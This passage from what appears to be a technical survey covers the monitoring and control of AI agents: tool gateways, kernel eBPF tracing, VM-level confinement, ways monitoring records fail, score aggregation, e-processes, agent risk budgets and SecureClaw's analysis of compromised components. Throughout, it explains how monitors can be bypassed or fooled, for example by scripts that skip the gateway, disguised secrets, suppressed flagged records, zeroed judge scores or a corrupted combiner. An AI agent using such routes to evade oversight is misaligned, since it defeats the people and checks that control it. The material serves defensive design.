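The gateway's main weakness appeared with real MCP services. In one workflow, the agent read a secret with permission and then sent it as ordinary text to a permitted destination. Each call was allowed, so the basic gateway and the basic version of HCP both allowed the leak. A stricter version blocked all external sends after a sensitive read. That stopped the leak, but it also blocked unrelated, legitimate notes and a permitted copy of the secret to a private file. Another version gave the agent a sealed reference instead of the secret's text. This allowed the notes and prevented the leak, unless the agent already knew the secret. Every design released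 the secret when its label was missing or wrong.

Someone therefore has to get the labels right. The gateway also depends on the adapters, small programs that connect it to each tool and declare what the tool will do. Liu assumes that these declarations are accurate. Liu also does not claim that the gateway mediates the operating system's own input and output, so it does not record a script that contacts the bank directly. The gateway is fast enough to use. A file copy took 2.28 milliseconds without checks, and the gateway added at most 0.1 milliseconds to the median.

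### The operating-system kernel

The kernel is the core of the operating system. An ordinary program has to make a system call to the kernel to open a file or a network connection, whether the program is a registered tool or a script the agent wrote.

Monitors on Linux usually observe these calls with eBPF. *ClawLess* (2026) explains that eBPF runs custom programs safely inside the kernel without changing the kernel's source code. An engineer attaches a small program to a hook, such as the start or end of a system call, and the kernel runs it each time that event occurs. Before the program is loaded, the kernel's verifier checks, for example, that it accesses memory only in valid ways, and rejects it if this can't be confirmed. The program can store information between events in tables called maps, and it sends its records to an ordinary program through a buffer.

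*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that control agents' actions, states that evading kernel hooks requires compromising the kernel or running outside the monitored environment. *ClawLess* uses eBPF under the assumption that agents can attack any security mechanism and will eventually turn malicious. A hook in the agent's own process would be of little use against such an agent.

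A kernel record shows that a process opened a file, wrote some data or connected to an address, but gives little indication of why. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* concludes that kernel monitoring can enforce fixed prohibitions, such as a list of forbidden addresses, but cannot determine whether an action matches what the user wanted or whether several permitted actions together break a policy. A payment cap, for example, is hard to enforce from the kernel because the amount is usually encrypted before the kernel handles the message. The specification forbids vendors from claiming compliance based on kernel monitoring alone.

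Several research tools try to link kernel events to the model's requests. AgentSight, an earlier tool, matches them afterwards by comparing times, arguments and which process started which. This fails when the effect comes much later or from an unrelated process. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches the link to the event itself. It hooks the encryption library's functions, where messages to and from the model are still readable, and gives each new prompt a number. The number then spreads from a process to its children, to files it writes, to any process that later opens those files, and across network connections.

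In one case study, an agent scheduled a harmful command, and the system's own scheduler ran it after the agent had exited. AgentLoupe traced the command back to the user request that led to it. In the other, AgentLoupe linked a session that wrote an instruction into a file to a later session that followed it. Bao and colleagues found that the tool slowed three tasks by 4.5%, 7.7% and 8.0%. The two case studies show that the method can work, but the researchers have not measured how often it misses a link or creates a false one.

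AgentLoupe recovers the meaning but gives up part of the kernel's protection, because it captures system calls in the kernel but gets the text by hooking an encryption library inside the agent's process. Hempel and colleagues, who built the KAIROS monitor, note that such hooks depend on the particular library. If a program uses a different one, the record still contains the kernel events but not the conversation that explains them.

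Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, leave the text out and track only processes and files. The tool starts by marking the agent's process and then applies four rules:

- A process passes its mark to every process it starts.
- A marked process marks each regular file it writes.
- A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- When a marked process ends, its parent becomes marked.

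The last rule deliberately errs towards too many marks, since a parent may never use what its child produced. In the test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and an independent program read it later. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two storage methods and two processor types. Langfuse, which records events reported by the application, had no record of what happened after the file left the agent's program. All the runs used the same scripted workload, so they show that the result is repeatable but don't test other kinds of behaviour. The slowdown was between 0.2% and 3.5%.

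Cui and colleagues report that the tool does not record memory-mapped files or some asynchronous operations. They leave network connections for future work, so the tool would not record a payment. It also loses a file's mark when the computer restarts or the kernel clears its cached information about the file. The design assumes that the kernel, the eBPF system and the program that loads the hooks are trustworthy.

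Neither tool blocks anything. Agent-Warden records an operation after it has succeeded, which keeps failed attempts out of the history but is too late to prevent the operation. A kernel monitor that enforces a policy must use hooks that run before the operation, and its policy can use only the information available then.

### An isolation boundary around the whole agent

KAIROS runs all of the agent's processes in one virtual machine, so it does not have to determine which processes belong to the agent. Hempel and colleagues define observable behaviour as the sequence of effects that the monitor has released, and they derive KAIROS's three confinement guarantees from this definition. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor, because each effect in the sequence went through a decision. No effect becomes irreversible before its release, because effects become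 irreversible only when they enter the sequence. A refused effect stays invisible because it never enters the sequence.

The derivation is short because the result follows almost directly from the definitions. Whether a real system has these properties depends on the earlier assumptions about the channels, the model's provider, the host and the monitor. The analysis also excludes escapes from the virtual machine, covert channels, attacks that only make the system unavailable, and harm caused by the text of the agent's answer.

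The monitor applies file changes to a copy, and it can hold back a web request that would change something elsewhere while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real reply, such as the contents of a page, the monitor has to decide whether to allow the request before it goes out. A proxy outside the virtual machine decrypts the traffic, so the record includes the content of web requests whichever encryption library the agent uses. The delay averaged 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.15 milliseconds per web request, which is negligible compared with a model's response time.

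The monitor also loses some meaning here, because it does not receive the name of the tool or the role of each argument, although a rule can still refer to a file path, a destination or a piece of content. It determines where a value came from by comparing it with text that the agent has already received, ignoring capitalization and spaces. The comparison fails if the agent rewrites a trusted address, and the monitor then defers the action, which is safe. It also fails when the agent disguises a private key, in which case the monitor may release the key. For this reason, Hempel and colleagues evaluate authorization only for agents that do not deliberately disguise values, although they claim confinement against any agent.

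The missing information makes ordinary tasks harder to complete. The agent completed 42.7% of them when the monitor refused everything the written policy could not approve, compared with 85.1% when a second model decided the doubtful cases. The benchmark's adapter supplied named tool calls, which a real boundary would not have, so the written policy might decide even fewer cases in practice.

Hempel and colleagues consider control at the tool interface and control at the boundary complementary. An engineer who installs both can also compare their records: if an effect reaches the boundary and no tool call accounts for it, something has bypassed the gateway. KAIROS can hold a deferred effect during the comparison, whereas comparing finished logs would reveal the bypass only after the effect had occurred.

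### Omission, distortion, delay and loss under load

The records from any of these positions can be wrong in four ways, which break different conditions of the proof.

*Omission* occurs when an action takes a route with no hook. Every use of that route breaks the condition that the instrumentation records every relevant action. Numbering the events does not help, because an unrecorded action never receives a number. The remedy is to close the route or add a second capture position that covers it.

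*Distortion* means that a record exists but is false or incomplete, which breaks the condition that each record is true. Liu's mislabelled secrets are an example. AgentLoupe captures at most about 128 kilobytes of a message, so its record of a longer message is incomplete, though AgentLoupe flags this. Distortion can also break the condition that enforcement applies to the same action the monitor checked. If a gateway accepts the caller's statement about which file a call will open, it may approve one file while the tool opens another.

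*Delay* breaks the condition that a record arrives before the decisions that depend on it. The late permission checks that Zhang and colleagues describe have this fault even though no network is involved. Variable delays also break the condition about order. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* notes that messages can arrive in any order even when nothing has failed, and that the simplest remedy is to store and sort them before processing. The monitor then has to wait for late messages, and so does any action that needs its verdict.

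*Loss under load* means the hook works but the record disappears before the monitor processes it. This breaks the same condition as omission, but only at busy times, so a test on a quiet system may not reveal it. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* shows how to build monitors that limit the effect of such gaps on their verdicts. Methods that tolerate loss can be too slow, however. The one in *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017) guarantees sound conclusions when messages are late or lost, but it did not scale to systems that produce thousands of events per second.

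The risk of losing events depends largely on whether the agent has to wait for the monitor. KAIROS holds a web request until the check is complete, so an overload slows the agent down. Agent-Warden writes its records to a buffer and lets the process continue, so a large enough burst could fill the buffer before the reader empties it. If the monitor detects the loss, it can return "unknown" and block the action. Otherwise, it will treat the remaining events as the full history.

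An agent under an attacker's control can also create the burst. In Dobrin and Chmiel's design, an overload should stop the agent's actions because the system fails closed. They have not yet tested whether heavy load could leave the client with an outdated signal that the control is still reachable.

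## Aggregation: how events and scores become one verdict, and how the verdict goes wrong

The monitor has to reduce the records it receives to a single verdict. A payment monitor adds up amounts, and an email monitor may combine scores from several judges. The combining rule determines how far one missing or false input can shift the result, and whether that shift makes the monitor block too much or let too much through.

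### Six combining rules

In this table there are *n* inputs, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and a higher value means more danger. For the median, *n* is odd.

| Rule | Formula | Effect of one missing input | Effect of one false input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-flag (maximum) | max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | Can lose an alarm, never causes one | A high value forces a block; a low one acts like a missing input |
| Running total | *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ | Total too low by the missing amount | Either direction, by the full size of the error |
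| Average | (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ)/*n* | Shifts towards the remaining inputs | Either direction, by 1/*n* of the error |
| Median | Middle value after sorting | Shifts at most halfway to a neighbouring value | Shifts at most to a neighbouring value |
| Majority vote | More than *n*/2 inputs flag | Matters only when the vote is close | Matters only when the vote is close |
| Product | *x*₁ × … × *x*ₙ | Divides the result by the missing factor | Either direction; a single zero erases everything |

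Suppose five judges score a forbidden email 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and the monitor blocks any email whose combined score reaches 0.5. If the monitor averages the scores, an attacker who can push individual scores to zero needs to change only two, since zeroing the 0.9 and one 0.8 lowers the average to 0.42. The attacker must change three scores if the monitor uses the median or a majority vote, and all five under the any-flag rule, where one judge's flag is enough to block the email.

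The ranking is reversed for a harmless email. If four judges give it 0.1 and a faulty fifth gives it 1, the any-flag rule blocks it, whereas the average is 0.28 and the median is 0.1. The any-flag rule protects well against missed violations, but it also lets any one judge stop the agent.

The median tolerates false scores less well when the honest judges disagree. If the judges' scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the median is 0.6 and the monitor blocks the email. Changing the 0.9 to zero lowers the median to 0.3, and the email goes out. As long as fewer than half the scores are false, the median stays within the range of the honest ones, but if the threshold also lies within that range, false scores can still change the verdict.

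A running total has no tolerance for recording errors. The unrecorded $400 transfer in the earlier payments example left the counter $400 too low, and the error would have lasted until the counter reset. A false record could do more damage if the monitor accepted negative amounts, since a fake refund would restore allowance already spent. Ray's counters prevent this because they only go up. A duplicated record would still count one payment twice and block legitimate payments later.

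An average weights every input equally, so a source that supplies more inputs has more influence on the result. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a coding agent that chooses software libraries by their reported success rates. An attacker sends false failure reports for secure libraries and false success reports for a malicious one, and the agent starts recommending the malicious library to other users. The paper advises operators to check whether one source supplies a disproportionate share of the reports, such as 90% of the bad outcomes for a tool. Averaging within each source before averaging across sources would also help, unless the attacker can easily create new sources.

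Attackers can sometimes supply false inputs without breaking into anything. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on agents that manage computer clusters. Crafted requests left misleading entries in the telemetry (the measurements and logs a system reports about itself), and the agents acted on those entries and compromised their own clusters. Cleaning the telemetry according to its expected structure blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance.

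The combiner also needs a rule for missing data. If a judge crashes and the combiner fills in a zero, it replaces a missing score with a false one. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) tested agents that diagnose faults from operating records. With conventional formats, 26.7% of the agents' suspicions were false, partly because they mistook dropped log packets for silent failures. The paper's verifier reported the loss in all 30 trials in which the researchers cut the network, labeling it a gap in 28 and a truncated record in two. A combiner that receives such a warning can fail closed. The trials covered only records lost in transit, not actions that no hook had recorded.

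### False inputs and a corrupted combiner

Everything so far assumes that the combiner applies its rule correctly. An attacker who changes the program that computes the median can make it return 0.1 for any five scores. Robust rules tolerate a limited number of false inputs, but they do not protect against a corrupted combiner. Adding judges does not help either, because every score still goes through the same program, which makes the combiner a single point of failure.

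The attacker may only have to change a setting, not the program. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* gives the example of a settings change that redefines success from HTTP 200, the web's code for a normal response, to HTTP 404, the code for a missing page. Every input is still true and the arithmetic is still correct, but the agent learns to prefer whatever fails. In the payments example, somebody could raise the cap *c*, or shorten the day length *W* so that new allowances open more often. The paper recommends auditing the log of such changes.

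An investigator can tell a faulty combiner from false inputs by recomputing the verdict from the recorded inputs with a separate program and a known-good copy of the settings. If the new verdict differs from the original, the combiner is probably at fault. If the verdicts match, the combiner probably worked, but the inputs may still be false.

### When several judges miss the same violation

Operators often add judges in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Ray gives limits on how much this can achieve for a gate that blocks whenever any of *m* judges flags an action. Let β₁ to βₘ be the judges' miss probabilities and α₁ to αₘ their false-alarm probabilities. The gate misses a violation only if every judge misses it, and

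max(0, β₁ + … + βₘ − *m* + 1) ≤ P(all miss) ≤ min(β₁, …, βₘ).

It blocks a legitimate action if at least one judge raises a false alarm, and

max(α₁, …, αₘ) ≤ P(any false alarm) ≤ min(1, α₁ + … + αₘ).

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits, which hold however the judges' errors depend on one another. The upper limit on misses is the best judge's miss rate, because the judges can all miss only when that judge misses too.

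Suppose a gate blocks an action when any of three judges flags it, and each judge misses 10% of violations. If their errors are independent, the gate misses 0.1% of violations. If they all miss the same violations, it misses 10%, no better than a single judge. An operator who knows only the individual rates therefore can't guarantee that the two extra judges catch more violations. But the extra judges can block more legitimate actions. If each has a 10% false alarm rate, the three together could block up to 30%.

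*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example between these extremes, in which two steps each fail 5% of the time. If the failures were independent, both steps would fail 0.25% of the time. With the correlation measured in the paper, both fail 1.67% of the time, or 6.7 times as often, and the chance that at least one fails drops from 9.75% to 8.33%. If two judges in an any-flag gate had these error rates and this correlation, the gate would miss far more violations and block slightly fewer legitimate actions than it would if the judges' errors were independent.

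There is reason to expect correlated misses under attack. Ray inserted the same false approval for every judge, and most of them missed more violations as a result.

Correlation also limits majority votes. According to *SoK* (2026), which covers economic infrastructure for AI agents, *n* evaluators whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ have an effective number of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.2, ten evaluators are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to 4.8, and no number is equivalent to more than 5. The paper also proves that if each evaluator errs with probability *e*, then at any committee size there are some committees whose majority errs with probability at least ρ*e*. So when *e* = 10% and ρ = 0.2, committee size alone cannot guarantee a majority error below 2%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds a similar ceiling for panels of language-model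 judges.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) is more optimistic, and concludes that the errors of the four judges it studied were approximately independent. The judges sometimes changed their verdicts on clear cases without good reason. In every pair, both judges did this on less than 20% of the cases where at least one did. Independence would produce an overlap of 20% if each judge changed its verdict on a third of the cases. But if each did so on only 5%, independence would produce an overlap of about 3%, and 20% would be a sign of strong dependence.

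Measuring how often components work together avoids the need to assume they are independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) considers four components that each work 75% of the time. If they are independent, there is a 32% chance that all four work, but without that assumption the guaranteed minimum is zero. In one of the paper's experiments, measurements of joint behaviour gave a guaranteed minimum of 41%, compared with 25% from measurements of pairs alone. Guessing the correlation is risky. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) models gates that release a model if it passes at least *r* of *k* tests. In an illustrative calculation, misjudging the correlation by a factor of two did more harm than setting *r* wrong by one.

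For an any-flag gate, the operator can more simply treat the highest score as the output of a single judge and calibrate the threshold on that, as in Ray's Theorem 4. The sample then already reflects any correlation between the judges, provided that future violations resemble the sampled ones.

### Evidence that multiplies

Some monitors look for a pattern that no single action reveals, such as a gradual rise in suspicious behaviour. They can use an e-process, which works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing is wrong. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler cannot expect to profit, and by Ville's inequality the chance of the money ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, the monitor raises the alarm when the total reaches $20. This limit holds even if the operator checks the total after every observation.

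Suppose the hypothesis is that at most 10% of an agent's actions deserve a flag. The monitor multiplies its total by 2 after each flagged action and by 8/9 after each unflagged one. For an agent at exactly 10%, the average factor is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1,

so the bet is fair. At a lower rate the average falls below 1. Five flagged actions in a row take the total from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the alarm sounds at the fifth. If the record of one of them disappears, the total is 16 and the monitor stays silent. If a false record shows one of the five as unflagged, the total is about 14.

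The theorem bounds false alarms but not misses. A monitor that multiplied by 1 every time would satisfy it and never detect anything. "5% error control" therefore limits only how often a monitor will disturb a well-behaved agent, and the operator needs separate evidence about how often it will catch a misbehaving one.

Whether lost records break the theorem depends on how they were lost. Suppose an overloaded system keeps the flagged actions and discards the rest to save space. Each discarded record leaves the total unchanged, so the average factor for an agent at exactly 10% becomes

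0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1.

The total can now only rise, and the alarm sounds at the fifth flagged action. Any agent that keeps working at the permitted rate will eventually reach a fifth, so the false-alarm rate is 100% instead of 5%.

An attacker would do the opposite and suppress the flagged actions. The average factor is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.9, and the total never rises, so the monitor never raises an alarm. This satisfies the theorem's false-alarm bound, but it is the worse outcome for safety.

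A monitor can skip observations without breaking the bound if it decides whether to skip each one before seeing it. It might use only every second action or toss a coin for each, and the decision may depend on earlier observations. The factors it does use still average at most 1 when nothing is wrong, since skipping an observation in advance is the same as betting nothing on it. Skipping only slows detection. Real overloads may drop observations based on their content, for example if suspicious actions produce longer records and a full buffer rejects long records first.

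Each factor must be a fair bet given everything that came before. *Safe Testing* (2019) notes that an evidence value recomputed from the whole sample at each step does not generally have this property. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever such a value looks large may therefore exceed its false-alarm limit.

### A monitor for learned barrier certificates

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies an e-process to a certificate that may be wrong. A barrier certificate is a function *B* that assigns a non-negative number to every state of a system, such as the position of a robot arm. It must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value must never increase from one step to the next. If both conditions hold, a system that starts in state *x*₀ stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − *B*(*x*₀). For example,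 if *B*(*x*₀) is 0.02, that probability is at least 98%.

When engineers learn *B* from data, the condition about expected values may fail in places the data did not cover, or after the environment changes. The monitor therefore observes the change δ = *B*(new state) − *B*(old state) at each step and multiplies its evidence by

1 + λδ.

The monitor sets the bet size λ ≥ 0 before it observes the new state. If the certificate is valid, δ is at most zero on average, so the factor is at most 1 on average and the false-alarm bound follows. The monitor raises λ when recent changes have been mostly upward, but keeps it at or below 1/*B*(old state) so that the factor can't become negative.

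The factor can still be exactly zero. If the bet is at its maximum and a faulty sensor makes *B* appear to be 0, the factor is 1 − 1 = 0. The evidence then stays at zero for the rest of the run, so one false reading can silence this monitor until it restarts. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the observed states are the true ones.

Cao and colleagues tested a valid certificate with 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states and a false-alarm limit of 5%. The highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. They then tested how often alarms and danger coincide. In one system with an invalid certificate, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, although none of them became unsafe. In another, 42.9% of runs became unsafe without intervention, and stopping at the alarm reduced this only to 22.7%. Both results are consistent with the monitor testing whether the certificate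 is valid, not whether an accident is coming.

The researchers also injected faults into a robot arm controlled by a pre-trained model. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs, and stopping it at the alarm reduced this to 19. Most of the missed exits came within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. The reduction to 19 required a setting that makes early alarms easier. With the ordinary threshold, 40 runs still left the workspace. The early-alarm setting raises the theorem's limit on false alarms from the nominal 10% to about 27%, although no fault-free run raised an alarm.

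### Risk budgets in a tree of agents

An agent may create other agents to help with a task, and these may create more. If each has a small chance of causing serious harm, a monitor needs to add up the chances across the whole tree. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes a shared budget for this risk. New agents start in a sandbox where external controls prevent the harm in question, and creating them uses none of the budget. Some of the budget is used when a program called the governor lets one of them take an irreversible action.

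For the *i*-th permission, the governor needs a certificate that the probability of harm, given everything known so far, is at most *a*ᵢ. It deducts *a*ᵢ from the remaining budget and refuses the request if too little is left. If the whole task starts with a budget δ, then

P(any harm) ≤ *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … ≤ δ.

The proof adds up the individual probabilities, so it holds however the agents' failures are correlated and however the tree grows. A parent may pass part of its budget to a child but cannot copy it. The governor approves a request and deducts the charge in one indivisible operation, so two parallel requests cannot spend the same balance.

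The words "given everything known so far" are essential. Wang imagines that half of all candidate agents are harmless and the other half cause harm with probability 2*r*. A judge that reports *r* for every agent is right on average. But if the parent can recognise the harmful half and requests permission only for those agents, perhaps because it escalates only difficult cases, the true risk is 2*r* every time. Five charges of 1% would then use up a 5% budget, while the bound on actual harm would be 10%. An ordinary calibration sample would not reveal this, because the judge's scores are accurate on average until the parent starts selecting.

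Shared defects are another problem for small charges. If a library that every agent uses has a 1% chance of containing a bug that causes catastrophe, the total risk is at least 1%, however safe each agent is otherwise. A valid certificate has to include that 1%, so we again have to measure dependence.

Wang also calculates what happens without a budget in a simplified tree where each agent that has permission to act causes harm with probability 0.5%. If each agent passes that permission to 0.6 others on average, the probability of harm somewhere in the tree is 1.2%. If the average is 1.4, the probability is 51.9%. Cutting each agent's risk to 0.001% then only lowers the total to 51.1%, because the tree can keep growing forever. Real trees have limits, so these figures are mainly a warning about passing on permissions freely.

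The governor keeps the balance, checks the certificates and grants the permissions, so an attacker who controls it can grant permissions without deducting anything from the balance. Wang states that the guarantee does not apply in that case. The guarantee also depends on the sandbox, because the sum does not include harm that an agent causes from inside the sandbox.

### One unverifiable agent in a chain

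Agents can also work in sequence, each using the previous one's output. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) studies how an outsider could verify that each agent ran the model it claims to run. In one method, replay, the verifier reruns the declared model on the recorded input and compares the outputs. This requires a model that gives nearly the same answer each time. Across nine models, the similarity between repeated outputs ranged from 0.987 for Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5, where 1 means identical text.

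Suppose a chain has five agents and the second cannot be verified. An attacker may have replaced its model and altered its output. The third, fourth and fifth agents can all pass replay, but this shows only that they correctly processed what they received. Zhou's Chain Verifiability Theorem generalises this: no output after the first unverifiable agent can be traced back to a legitimate computation, even if every later agent is fully reproducible. Digital signatures do not solve this, because they show who sent a message and not which model produced it.

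Zhou recommends placing the most reproducible models in the middle of a chain and the least reproducible only at the end, where no later agent depends on their output. Where that is impossible, a checkpoint can restore verification for the agents after it. The checkpoint might be a human review, a second run of the same step, or hardware that attests which code ran. Human review seems the weakest of the three, because a reviewer can judge whether an output looks acceptable but usually cannot tell which model wrote it.

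The theorem is about where an output came from, which some certificates do not depend on. For example, a payment cap at the bank's interface limits what the fifth agent can spend, whatever happened earlier in the chain. The theorem matters when the monitor's verdict depends on what the agents report. A final agent might summarise earlier safety checks, for instance, and the monitor might release a payment because the summary lists them all as passed.

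### Comparing signals from different sources

An operator can look for false or missing inputs by comparing signals that should agree. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and cloud services, gives the example of an agent that investigates a slow service by querying numerical measurements, logs, and traces of each request's path through the system. An operator could check these against one another, since a slow request should usually show up in all three. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* suggests comparing the events a client sent with those the analytics system received, because a difference may mean that events were lost or tampered with.

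In the earlier payments example, the agent sent $400 through a script that bypassed the monitor's hook. The monitor's counter and log both depend on that hook, so they would agree with each other while both missing the payment. Comparing the counter with the bank's statement would reveal it. Agreement between two signals is therefore good evidence only if the same fault could not have affected both.

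A mismatch does not show which signal is false, and late records often cause harmless mismatches. The operator therefore has to allow some margin of difference before raising an alarm, and an attacker can try to stay within that margin. A bank statement that arrives at midnight also comes too late to recover the $400.

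## What is lost when a trusted component is compromised or fails

A guarantee can also fail because an attacker takes over part of the monitoring layer or that part stops working. The damage depends on which part it is. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) measures how well an agent system with four trusted components resists attacks on the agent, then analyses which guarantees end when an attacker controls each component.

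### SecureClaw with every trusted component intact

SecureClaw controls which actions an agent can carry out and which private data reaches the agent's runtime, the program that runs the agent. Ma and Schmid tested it on three benchmarks using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024.

| Benchmark | What counts as a successful attack | Undefended agent | SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | The agent carries out the attacker's goal | 91.65% | 0 of 2,000 |
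| AgentDojo | The agent carries out the attacker's goal | 31.48% | 4 of 629 (0.64%) |
| AgentLeak | Private data appears in the final answer, a message between agents or shared memory | 93.95% | 16 of 496 (3.23%) |

Zero successful attacks in 2,000 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.18%, at 95% confidence. With SecureClaw, no Agent Security Bench attacks succeeded against four other models either, although 49.8% to 85.4% succeeded against three of them without it. The agent completed 60.8% of its ordinary tasks on AgentDojo with SecureClaw, compared with 70.1% without it.

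All four attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo used actions the policy allowed. In three, the attacker had chosen the person or account the action targeted, and in the fourth, the agent changed the wrong object. A more detailed policy might have stopped these attacks, but no component had malfunctioned.

The benchmarks attack the agent through the text it reads. Ma and Schmid also tested a harsher case, in which an attacker controls the whole runtime, by submitting 25 forged, altered or reused requests. SecureClaw refused all 25 and accepted four legitimate ones. The four trusted components worked as designed in all these tests, so the results are good evidence of how the system handles a hostile agent, but they don't show what happens when the monitor itself is hostile.

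### How the four components share the work

Suppose an agent has to read an invoice and send it to a manager for approval. The *gateway* fetches the invoice and puts it in the *data store*. The agent receives only a reference ID and a short summary, such as the vendor, the amount and the due date. When the agent proposes to send the invoice, the gateway adds the user's identity and the session and writes the complete request ρ in a fixed format, Canon(ρ). It then computes a keyed fingerprint

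*h* = HMAC(*k*, Canon(ρ)),

where *k* is a secret key that only trusted components hold. The *policy engine* approves or refuses the request with that exact fingerprint. The *executor* is the enforcement point and the only component that can call the email service. It recomputes *h* from the request it is about to carry out, checks that the approval is recent and unused, and only then fetches the invoice and sends it. If a hostile runtime changes the recipient after the approval, the fingerprint no longer matches and the executor refuses.

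Ma and Schmid prove two main guarantees. *Authorization* means that the executor carries out only requests that the policy engine approved, exactly as approved and only once. *Secrecy* means that protected data never reaches the runtime, except through the summaries. This exception matters in practice. When the researchers summarised 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one sensitive place, the summaries also differed in 35 of the pairs.

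The bounds in the proofs are tiny. To break secrecy through the reference IDs, an attacker would have to guess one. With *q* guesses, *N* valid IDs and IDs of κ bits, the chance of success is at most *qN*/2^κ, plus a negligible term for the method that generates the IDs. For a billion guesses, a million IDs and 128 bits, the first term is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴.

The proofs assign no probability to the other premises. They assume that every outside action goes through the executor, that the gateway recognises every protected field, that clocks roughly agree, and that the list of used approvals survives a crash. Ma and Schmid tested one of these premises by leaving a random 1% of protected fields unmarked. Protected values then leaked in 18 of 496 attacked scenarios, or 3.6%, compared with none when every field was marked. In the δ + *q* bound from earlier, the failure of this one assumption contributes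 about 22 orders of magnitude more than the proven term.

### One compromised component at a time

Ma and Schmid's appendix lists what an attacker gains by controlling each component.

| Component under attacker's control | Authorization | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | Holds | Holds, apart from the summaries |
| Gateway | Approvals may lose their meaning | Fails |
| Data store | Holds, unless the attacker can alter the labels on stored data | Fails |
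| Policy engine | Fails | The attacker can read what the engine receives |
| Executor | Fails completely | The attacker may read any data the executor fetches |

A compromised gateway can disclose the private data, since all of it passes through the gateway. It can also undermine authorization because it supplies the user's identity. It could attach the name of someone with wider permissions to a request. The policy engine would approve the request as if it came from that person, and the executor would find a matching fingerprint, because the fingerprint covers the false name too.

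An attacker who controls the data store can read its contents. If the attacker can also change which ID belongs to which document, the executor may send a confidential contract instead of the invoice the policy engine approved. Protecting the link between IDs and documents separately would limit the attacker to reading the store's contents.

If the policy engine is compromised, it can approve forbidden requests, and the executor carries them out because the approvals are genuine. Such a request could email private data to the attacker even though the runtime never received the data. A compromised executor needs no approval because it can call the outside services directly.

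SecureClaw also has an optional version that splits the policy engine into two evaluators so that neither can read the request it is checking. This protects privacy as long as both follow the protocol and do not share what they receive. But an attacker who controls either one can submit a wrong result with a valid authentication code, so authorization is no longer guaranteed even if the other evaluator is honest. The split raises the number of evaluators that can break authorization from one to two.

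This analysis is based on reading the design, not on experiments with compromised components. The closest experiment removed a mechanism entirely. Private data appeared in messages between agents in 5 of 24 attacked cases without reference IDs, and in none with the IDs but no executor check. The sample is small, but the results are consistent with the table's division into two separate guarantees.

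### A fault tree for five necessary components

An engineer can find single points of failure by drawing a fault tree. The unwanted event goes at the top, and the failures that could cause it go underneath, joined by OR (any one is enough) or AND (all are necessary). For the payment monitor with one copy of each stage, the tree is simple:

```
The payment guarantee no longer holds
└─ OR
   ├─ capture fails        0.001
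   ├─ transport fails      0.001
   ├─ aggregation fails    0.001
   ├─ decision fails       0.001
   └─ enforcement fails    0.001
```

If the failures are independent, the probability of the top event is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ = 1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.00499,

or about 0.005. If nobody knows whether they are independent, the probability lies between 0.001, when all five always fail together, and 0.005, when no two ever do.

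A component is a single point of failure if its failure alone causes the top event. All five stages are single points of failure, so making four of them perfect would still leave a risk of 0.001.

A second, independent hook would put an AND gate under "capture fails", because both hooks would have to fail. The probability of that is one in a million, and the total would drop to about 0.004. But if both hooks run on the same kernel, a kernel fault disables both, so the kernel fault belongs directly under the OR gate as another single point of failure.

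Each guarantee needs its own tree. In SecureClaw's authorization tree, the gateway, the policy engine and the executor all sit directly under the OR gate, along with any route to an outside service that bypasses the executor. The data store belongs under that gate only if an attacker can alter its labels, but in the secrecy tree it is always directly under the OR gate.

### Loud and silent failure

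In practice, it matters whether anyone notices a failure, although the fault tree treats all failures alike. A loud failure stops a component or causes obvious errors, whereas a component that fails silently keeps producing answers, and the wrong ones look like the right ones. A crash of SecureClaw's executor is loud and fairly harmless, because no other component can call the outside services, so nothing is sent.

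Suppose a component runs for an average of 1,000 days before it fails. If an engineer notices the failure and repairs it within an hour, the component is faulty about 0.004% of the time. If the failure goes unnoticed for 100 days, the component is faulty for 100 days out of every 1,100, or about 9% of the time. To estimate whether a guarantee holds at a given moment, the operator should therefore enter the share of time that a component is faulty into the fault tree, rather than how often it fails.

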